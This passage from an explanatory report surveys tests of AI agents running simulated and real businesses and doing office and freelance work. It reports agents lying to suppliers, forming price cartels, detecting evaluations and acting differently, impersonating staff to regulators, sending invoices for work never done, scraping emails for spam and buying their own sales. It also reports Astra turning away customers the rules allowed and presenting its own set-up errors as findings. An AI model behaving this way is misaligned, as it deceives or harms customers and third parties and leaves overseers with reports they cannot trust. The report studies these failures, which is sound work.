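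Sonnet's results varied a great deal between runs. In its best run, it kept track of stock and daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. But its net worth grew in only three of the five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing.

Most breakdowns began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. The supplier's confirmation gave an arrival date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, although the goods sometimes came later in the day. The second agent then reported that the items weren't there. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem.

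In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business a failure and announced that it was closing. When its account kept being charged a $2 fee, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI, then refused to do anything more, saying the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's notice. o3-mini started describing its actions instead of carrying them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash started selling again after hundreds of despairing messages, when it noticed the date on an old delivery email.

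As in the Pokémon runs, most of the harm came from one false belief that the agent built on instead of checking. Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the agents failed because their memory filled up, and found only a weak correlation (0.167 across nine models) between the day a model's memory became full and the day it stopped selling. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. A full memory does, however, seem to be why the café agent in Stockholm later bought supplies it didn't need.

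This is fairly good evidence that the breakdowns did not come simply from feeding the models too much text. It is weaker evidence against forgetting as a cause, because once the memory is full, the agent loses old messages every day, and a lost message could cause trouble at any later point.

### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers now overcharge or promise one thing and deliver another, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Only the money in the bank at the end counts, so unsold stock adds nothing to the score.

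The table gives selected averages, most of them from September 2026. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a mid-November article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Bank balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
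| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

The most successful models keep working at the same rate throughout the simulated year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. In 2025, every model tended to slow down and stop a few months into the simulation, but this is no longer the main problem for the highest-ranked models.

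The best of these balances is only about a quarter of what a good player might earn. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, or about $173 a day.

The estimate suggests that scores in the simulation could be much higher than they are now. It is not a human baseline, however, and Epoch AI goes too far in concluding that top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. A good player's earnings would depend largely on how far the language models playing the suppliers will lower their prices, and an ordinary person might make far less than $173 a day. The one person who tried the first version made about $5, but had only five hours to learn a different set of rules.

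By September the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but a straight line would have predicted several of the other tests poorly, because their scores jumped within months.

### Lying and price-fixing

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location to compete for customers. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) explains that the agents can email one another under pseudonyms. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Reece (2026) quotes this episode from TechCrunch and advises against making an AI the CEO yet.

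Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and declined every time, but it lied to suppliers (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

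The instructions name profit as the agents' main goal and tell them, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". A model could take this to mean that honesty doesn't count, or that it is playing a game in which bluffing is allowed. But models given the same instructions behave very differently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in some of the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 did this even though it described price-fixing in its reasoning as unethical and illegal.

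If lying gets better prices, a more honest model may score lower without being less able. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessor and earned less. However, Opus 4.8 was also less robust against adversarial agents, which would hurt it with dishonest suppliers whether or not it lied itself. And GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model up to September, though Andon Labs never caught it lying. Running each model again with an explicit instruction to deal honestly would show how much of its income depends on deception.

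### Capable models with low scores

Newer models usually earn more, and most of the exceptions are Anthropic's models. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5. This could be chance, since each average is based on five or six runs and the margin of error listed for Opus 5 is $2,094. Chance is a less likely explanation for Fable 5.1, which made less than half as much as Opus 5.

The most striking case is Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with the vending machine but leads a general index of AI capability with a score of 65 (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). The two kinds of score don't always conflict. Gemini 4 Carbon, which tops the vending list, also took first place on the general index in October with a score of 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

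A post by Andon Labs, summarized by 新智元, offers a partial explanation. Fable 5.2 recognized that it was in a test and recalled from the published paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and a level of base sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap, customers' complaints as test questions, and the companies it dealt with as possibly fake. It was partly right, since the test's published description mentions failing suppliers and demands for refunds.

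Fable 5.2 traded timidly even though it remembered the paper. This kind of contamination would be expected to help, because a model that knows the structure of the demand formula could estimate the numbers from its sales and set better prices. Fable 5.2 instead placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things, and Andon Labs considers its caution only part of the reason for the low score.

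The high purchase prices could account for much of the shortfall. On an item that sells for twice its normal wholesale price, paying 40% more removes 40% of the profit, and Fable 5.2's profit for the year was about 43% below Gemini 4 Carbon's. The reason the model paid so much is less clear. It may have ordered little because it suspected a trap, or it may negotiate poorly for reasons unrelated to its suspicion that it was being tested.

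Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model more reckless. In slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), Fable 5 gives the fact that its customers are simulated as a reason not to pay them. A model that recognizes a simulation might therefore score too high or too low, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. The slides suggest making simulations more realistic or testing in the real world. Anthropic and Andon Labs had already done real-world testing with a shop in Project Vend, and Andon Labs later did it with whole businesses in MMM-Bench.

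For research, this is mainly a measurement problem. An agent in a real laboratory has less reason to think its results are fake. But an agent that wrongly suspected a trick could waste time on needless precautions, or take risks because it thought nothing was at stake.

### A simulated software company

Researchers have built many other simulated businesses. *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates vending machines at several sites, lists a supermarket, several single online shops, and a group of up to four online stores that share a warehouse. It also notes that the final balance does little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed, and that newer tests therefore track each part of the work separately.

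*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University, is one of the more complicated simulations. It puts an agent in charge of a subscription-software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for development and support, and negotiates with large customers. It acts by writing Python code and can search a company database of 19 tables.

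Customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets and standards. A customer subscribes if the product is good enough for its price, but the agent can't see that threshold and has to infer it from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. Spending on research may take weeks to pay off, or never do so, and competitors keep raising what customers expect. Almost everything follows fixed rules, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid what they see as a weakness of Vending-Bench, where a supplier played by a language model may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe.

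Sixteen models each ran the simulated business three times. Only three kept or increased their starting capital in their best run. Nine others lost part of it even in their best run, and four went bankrupt every time.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
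| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |

Reporting the best run makes the models look better than they usually were. GPT-5.6 Sol turned $1 million into more than $11 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best run and lost nearly all of it. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in every run but never made a profit.

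The successful models used different strategies. Opus 4.8 quickly gained a large number of customers, then dropped them all and relied on the cash it had built up. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster and had wound down its customer base by day 420. Giving up customers this way makes sense if only the final bank balance counts, but few owners would want it. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers to the end and continued to revise its plans until the last weeks.

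Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also better than weaker models at finding things out. Advertising works differently for each group of customers, and the agent has to learn from its own records which channel is best. Both models put more of their advertising money into the best channel than random choice would have, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse than chance. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their cash balance four weeks ahead more accurately than weaker models. Like research, these tasks require drawing conclusions from noisy records and using them to make predictions. Both models still had difficulty turning good analysis into a steadily profitable company.

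The length of the simulation seems to be at most part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues shortened it to 50 days, none of the models they tried finished with more money than it started with. Fifty days may be a harsh test, since a new company has to spend money before subscriptions bring any in. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that keeping up with a changing market is a large part of the difficulty.

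The harness affected results here too. The standard harness cleared the agent's history every simulated week and kept only a file of notes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their developers' own programming tools, Claude Code and Codex, than in the standard harness, and took far fewer steps per simulated day.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could in theory finish with about $2.2 billion, but this assumes that it wins all 26 groups of customers at the highest prices they would pay. The rule-based program, which uses no language model, is a more useful comparison. It fixes its prices, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use, and it made more money than any model tested.

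However, the program had an advantage because Chen and colleagues tried many combinations of settings in the simulator and kept the best, whereas each agent had to learn about the market while its money ran down. An automated researcher could run the same kind of search wherever a good simulator exists, but not with real customers or with an experiment that a laboratory can afford to run only once.

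## Running real businesses with real money

An agent running a real business can't start over, and its customers and suppliers don't follow rules written by a test designer. In 2025 and 2026, three companies had agents run businesses with real money. An office shop did best, losing money at first but later making a profit in most weeks. A café and a series of small online companies did much worse. None of the experiments had people run the same business under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the accounts alone how far the models were behind people.

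### The office shop

In early 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 spent about a month running a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, but Claudius was not told this.

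Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money, and that the steepest fall in its value came from metal cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what they cost. It also did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that sells online for $15. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

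Customers easily talked Claudius into discounts. One questioned its discount for Anthropic employees, since they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this episode.

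Claudius did better at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for harmful goods. Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures, and tried them in a second phase. It also switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The second-phase report of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes these changes, among others:

| Change | Result |
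|---|---|
| Claudius had to research price and delivery time before answering a request | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| The inventory system always showed what each item had cost | Intended to prevent sales at a loss |
| A second agent became chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds |
| A third agent took over custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit |

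Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the changes that helped most. The chief executive probably helped little, since it ran on the same model as Claudius and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The changes overlapped, and customers had also begun to tire of haggling, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

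Claudius could already search the web in the first phase, but it often didn't check a price until its instructions required it to. A laboratory could likewise give an automated researcher a checklist, at least for routine work where somebody knows in advance what needs checking.

The agents still had trouble with unusual requests. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

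In June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that, with the office machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Petersson has an interest in the answer and gave no human results for comparison, but the second phase makes the improvement believable. The shop was also easy to run in one respect, because its customers worked in the building and it didn't have to find them.

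### The café in Stockholm

On April 18, 2026, Andon Labs opened its café, managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. People make and serve the coffee, while Mona handles hiring, contracts and stock. The starting budget was a little over $21,000.

The agent set up the business competently. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that it read the lease, listed its tasks in order of priority, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. Landymore adds that it arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It charged one customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café's revenue in its first two weeks was roughly $4,700. If that includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

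The agent was much worse at everyday ordering. It bought 120 eggs although the café has no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that the agent then suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries, and a barista came in at 5 a.m. on a day off for one of them. It placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. It also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

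The agent's limited context window may explain its repeat purchases, but buying the eggs and canned tomatoes was a mistake even the first time.

By May the café had made about $5,700 in sales, and less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. Landymore blames needless supplies, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. The second explanation is more plausible, since gloves, napkins and canned tomatoes would hardly cost $16,000. At that stage the accounts gave little indication of whether the café could support itself.

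Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) found that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the agent's computing costs matched or exceeded the revenue. Even at $10 each, ten sales would not cover one barista's pay for a full day.

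Some of this decline had little to do with the agent. Andon Labs chose the site, and many early visitors came because an AI was in charge. Business Today (2026) describes a visitor who walked past the entrance twice because the sign was easy to miss. The visitor emailed the agent about it but got no reply during the visit because the agent works in 30-minute cycles. A human manager might also have lost the visitors who came out of curiosity, but the agent had more than six months to find other customers.

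In September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Andon Labs' AI-run store in the city was losing money, as was the company's café, although the store's employees were satisfied.

### Bottleneck Labs' trials

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents far less time and far fewer restrictions. For 24 hours in July 2026, it put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale. The agent had $350, an email account and full control of a Mac mini, and its instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

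Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* shows that the agent managed the code well but could not reach customers. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple and Meta. Some of the faults were in the harness, such as the bank's broken system for issuing cards, which Bottleneck Labs had not tested properly.

As the deadline approached, the agent spent $99.50 on 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for paying for the app, so it was using its own money to buy sales. It sent a lot of unwanted email. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. Meanwhile, the agent didn't notice Chrome using up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the crash.

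The second trial, which Bottleneck Labs published in September, gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to start their own businesses and make as much money as they could. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together, the agents spent about $360 of their starting money, and running the models cost around $2,800 more.

Qwen 3.8 offered to audit the code of public software projects. When email providers began to block its messages, it used the payment company Stripe, which sends invoices on a seller's behalf, to send strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. It considered whether this was too aggressive, then reasoned that the recipients had already received a free audit and that an invoice was a legitimate follow-up. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in unsolicited invoices. It also collected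 hundreds of email addresses from people who had posted on the forum Hacker News looking for work, and one of them complained of getting about three emails a day.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices when it found out. Most of the other agents paused themselves for much of the trial, and Meta's Muse stayed paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

The seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors in total. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4% as a typical share of visitors who buy something from human-run businesses advertising online. At that rate, 11 visitors would produce less than half a sale, so the lack of revenue is almost no evidence about whether people wanted the products. The agents failed at the earlier step of attracting visitors.

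### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

For Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), Andon Labs solved many of the access problems in advance. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email, and the agent could create other agents to help.

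Under the four rules Faisal lists, the businesses could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to make refunds easy, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The test ended after 77 hours, and Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit.

| Rank | Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
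| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

The individual results on Andon Labs' page add up to 12 sales and $2,742 in losses, which agrees with Faisal. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) also counts 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude. Its $698 revenue figure covers only Claude's sales, and the total for all three models was about $826. The $2,742 excludes the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

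Astra came first because it spent the least. Every business lost money, so a model could sell less without falling behind if it also bought less advertising, and Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have broken even and beaten all three models. Andon Labs says Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, but based this more on pessimism than on data. The other two models' losses suggest the pessimism may have been justified, but Astra spent too little to test this.

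Some of Astra's caution served no purpose. It interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon did many such tasks itself, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

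Adding each business's revenue to its loss gives what Fable must have spent:

| Fable's businesses | Sales | Revenue | Loss | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day funeral programs | 2 | $338 | $503 | $841 |
| Energy-code reports for builders | 4 | $316 | $134 | $450 |
| The other three | 5 | $44 | $376 | $420 |

The funeral business spent about $420 per $169 sale. The reports for builders came much closer to breaking even, at about $112 per $79 sale. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads, and Fable sold to 1.7% of the people who clicked. At the typical human rate of 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11. If those sales had been the same average size and had cost nothing extra to deliver, Fable's average loss would have been about $14, and it would have come first.

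This supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business. It also suggests that Fable's websites or offers were weaker than an ordinary advertiser's, although a four-day-old company with no reviews may convert fewer visitors no matter who runs it.

### Allowances for the models

The biggest weakness in all this evidence is that nobody gave a control group of people $1,000 each and the same 77 hours, rules and tools. Many of them would presumably have lost money too, since a new business pays for its website and first advertisements before it has any returning customers. If most people would have lost $150, Fable's $203 would look respectable. The closest comparison is the 4% rate, but it covers only one step of the work and comes from businesses under different conditions.

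The short time limit also rules out businesses that depend on reputation or repeat orders, and it makes advertising look worse than it might over a year. The café has had much longer, so its November figures are better evidence of lasting trouble, though they come from only one café.

The ban on contacting strangers ruled out a common way for a new service business to find its first clients. This probably didn't hurt the models much, because Bottleneck Labs' agents sent 2,797 emails without making a sale. Better-targeted messages might have worked, but those agents were free to write them.

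Barriers against bots are a stronger excuse, because an agent's failure to log in to a website that blocks it shows little about its business sense. The founder of a patient support group allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to promote GutCheck on the group's forum, but a bot check blocked it and the founder had to post the message. These barriers would matter less in research, where an agent can work with data and instruments that its own laboratory controls.

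These allowances don't excuse the café agent's ten orders in two days, or the eggs. The agent could have checked its past orders and asked the staff what equipment they had, and neither would have required more time or a better location. The allowances also don't excuse Astra for turning away customers the rules allowed it to serve, or Muse for sleeping through more than half of a 72-hour trial. They don't excuse Claudius's return to discounts either, though this is weaker evidence about current models because later versions of the shop largely overcame the problem.

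The false invoices and the paid testers also count against the models, but for a different reason. Qwen 3.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were resourceful enough to get around obstacles, but they used that skill to produce something that only looked like business. The equivalent in research would be an agent that arranges its data to show a result it couldn't get by experiment. A customer who receives a false invoice will complain, as several people did about the spam, but a false result may take much longer to be discovered.

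## Office and freelance work judged by employers' standards

Most workers do tasks for someone else, who decides whether the results are good enough to use. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and judged the results the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models, not even the two that top Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, met the standard it sets for its employees.

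Other tests of paid work give very different results. In one, AI agents matched the paid professional on 16% of freelance projects. In another, a model's files were at least as good as an expert's about 83% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the tasks and the grading.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand parts of his job to AI, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI then put together a larger collection of tasks. Results from an October round, which used slightly older models, show in some detail how the models fell short.

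That round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI graded AI models' work against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. They report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

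The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Fable 5.1 put too much information into its own. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text a model can produce, too low. In 22% of the runs, the model reached the limit while it was still reasoning and returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

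This kind of error can produce believable results. If a model gets 80% of questions right when it has room to finish, and the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random, its measured accuracy falls to about 62%. In practice the limit would probably cut off hard questions more often, because they take more reasoning, so the model would appear to fail on the questions a weak model would get wrong. Raising the limit and repeating the empty runs would have exposed the mistake.

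People make such mistakes too. OpenAI complained that the ARC-AGI-3 harness made its model look less able than it was. But so many empty answers should make a researcher suspect the set-up, and if someone reports them as a discovery, a colleague will need to check the rest of that person's work.

The scores are rough because there were only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. Going from 0% to 100% on a single task would raise a model's average by nine points. The tasks also all come from Epoch AI, a research organization whose work is unusual and often about AI itself. The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking similar models or estimating how much of the world's office work AI could do. They are better evidence that particular failures still happen in work that somebody needs done, and the tasks are closer to automated science than ordering food for a café is.

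The standard may also have been harder for the models to meet than it would be for people. A new employee can ask questions and usually gets comments on a first draft, while the models had to deliver finished work without either. An Epoch AI designer made a clean, simple chart for the graphics task, but presumably already knew the house style. A better human baseline would be several new hires working under the same restrictions, and some of them might also fail.

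Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping easy tasks is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but it makes the headline verdict less surprising, since the remaining tasks will mostly be ones models can't yet do. It has little effect on the average score, which would rise only from 65% to 68% if a twelfth task with a perfect score were added.

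### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of over 25 hours each.

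The agent has to do the whole project, and human evaluators compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The rate is meant to measure how often a paying client would accept the AI's work.

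When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, from the Chinese company Manus, automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Tech Brew (2025) reports that it would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer. That is about $287 per successful project, less than half the average price of $600, so it succeeded mostly on smaller jobs.

Some failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files. Others were harder to fix, such as work that skipped part of the instructions or looked amateurish. According to a reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

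By July 2026 the top score had risen to 16.1%, or about 39 projects, as Import AI (2026) notes. The Decoder gives the results for the newer models:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The last three models also had a better harness, according to the test makers' announcement, which Human Progress quotes. The better harness probably explains some of the improvement since 2025, but it is less likely to explain Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, since both were part of the same update. All these scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

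### Single files compared with professionals' work

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task calls for a document, spreadsheet, presentation or similar file, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours.

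A grader from the same field sees the task and two unlabeled files, one from the model and one from a human expert. Epoch AI describes the outcome as a win, tie or loss for the model.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with experts. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* calls this the rate at which the model did better than the expert, but the figure includes ties. GPT-5 came second with 38.8%, and the older GPT-4o had 12.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, and *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines that result with sample tasks. OpenAI reported about 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

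Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and gives them Elo ratings, as used in chess. These ratings are useful for comparing models with each other, but a rating alone doesn't measure how often a model's work matches a professional's.

Opus 4.1's win rate varied widely by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports 48% on presentations and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 did better on plain text, at 22%, and OpenAI found it the more accurate of the two models. Opus 4.1's overall lead may therefore be partly due to how its files looked. An employer would also care about appearance, but would be less forgiving of a wrong total in a well-formatted spreadsheet.

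### Who supplies the context

The three tests differ in what they give the model at the start and in what they count as success:

| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | A result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A detailed request for one file | A grader prefers the file to an expert's, or calls it a tie | About 83% of comparisons (GPT-5.4, March) |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance assignment | The whole project is at least as good as the professional's | 16.1% of projects (Claude Fable 5, July) |
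| Epoch AI's tasks | About what a new hire would know | The work meets the employer's full standard | None of six models succeeded (November) |

One GDPval task is to draw a band's stage plot, a diagram that shows a concert venue where to put the equipment. The request is detailed and includes labels for the five performers. The model must put lists of inputs and outputs side by side at the top and number the monitor speakers counterclockwise from stage right. It can ignore extra drum microphones because each venue will handle those.

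Whoever wrote this request had already made most of the decisions. In an ordinary office, the request might be "Can you send the venue our stage plot?", and the employee would have to find out who sings, what the venue needs and what to leave out. Epoch AI's tasks include more of this kind of work. For instance, Fable 5.1 had to work out from examples what makes a graphic suitable for Epoch AI, but failed to.

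In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third test. They expected models with better scores to be more useful, but thought the tasks were too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark released in December 2024, set up a fictional software company where agents could browse the web, write and run code, and message simulated colleagues. Some tasks required the agent to ask those colleagues for information it lacked. The best agent at the time completed about a quarter of all the tasks.

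Some newer models have done well in ORGWorld, a more demanding simulation. It puts agents through nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organization's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

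The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the best agents now seem able to cope with an office where they have to look for information. Missing context is therefore a less complete explanation for the failures at Epoch AI. Astra did not need a colleague to tell it that its own settings might have caused an empty answer.

### How strict grading changes the score

In 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat the expert in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons but automated only 1.7% of the RLI's freelance projects, according to the same reader's comment. The RLI projects include more animation and 3D design than the GDPval tasks, which probably accounts for some of the difference. They are also longer, and one bad part can make the whole project unacceptable.

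A rough calculation suggests that length alone could explain much of the drop from 38.8% to 1.7%. A 25-hour project is about as long as three and a half GDPval tasks. If a model must complete every part and has a 38.8% chance on each, it will finish about 4% of the projects (0.388³·⁵). This assumes that the parts are independent and equally hard, which isn't true of real projects.

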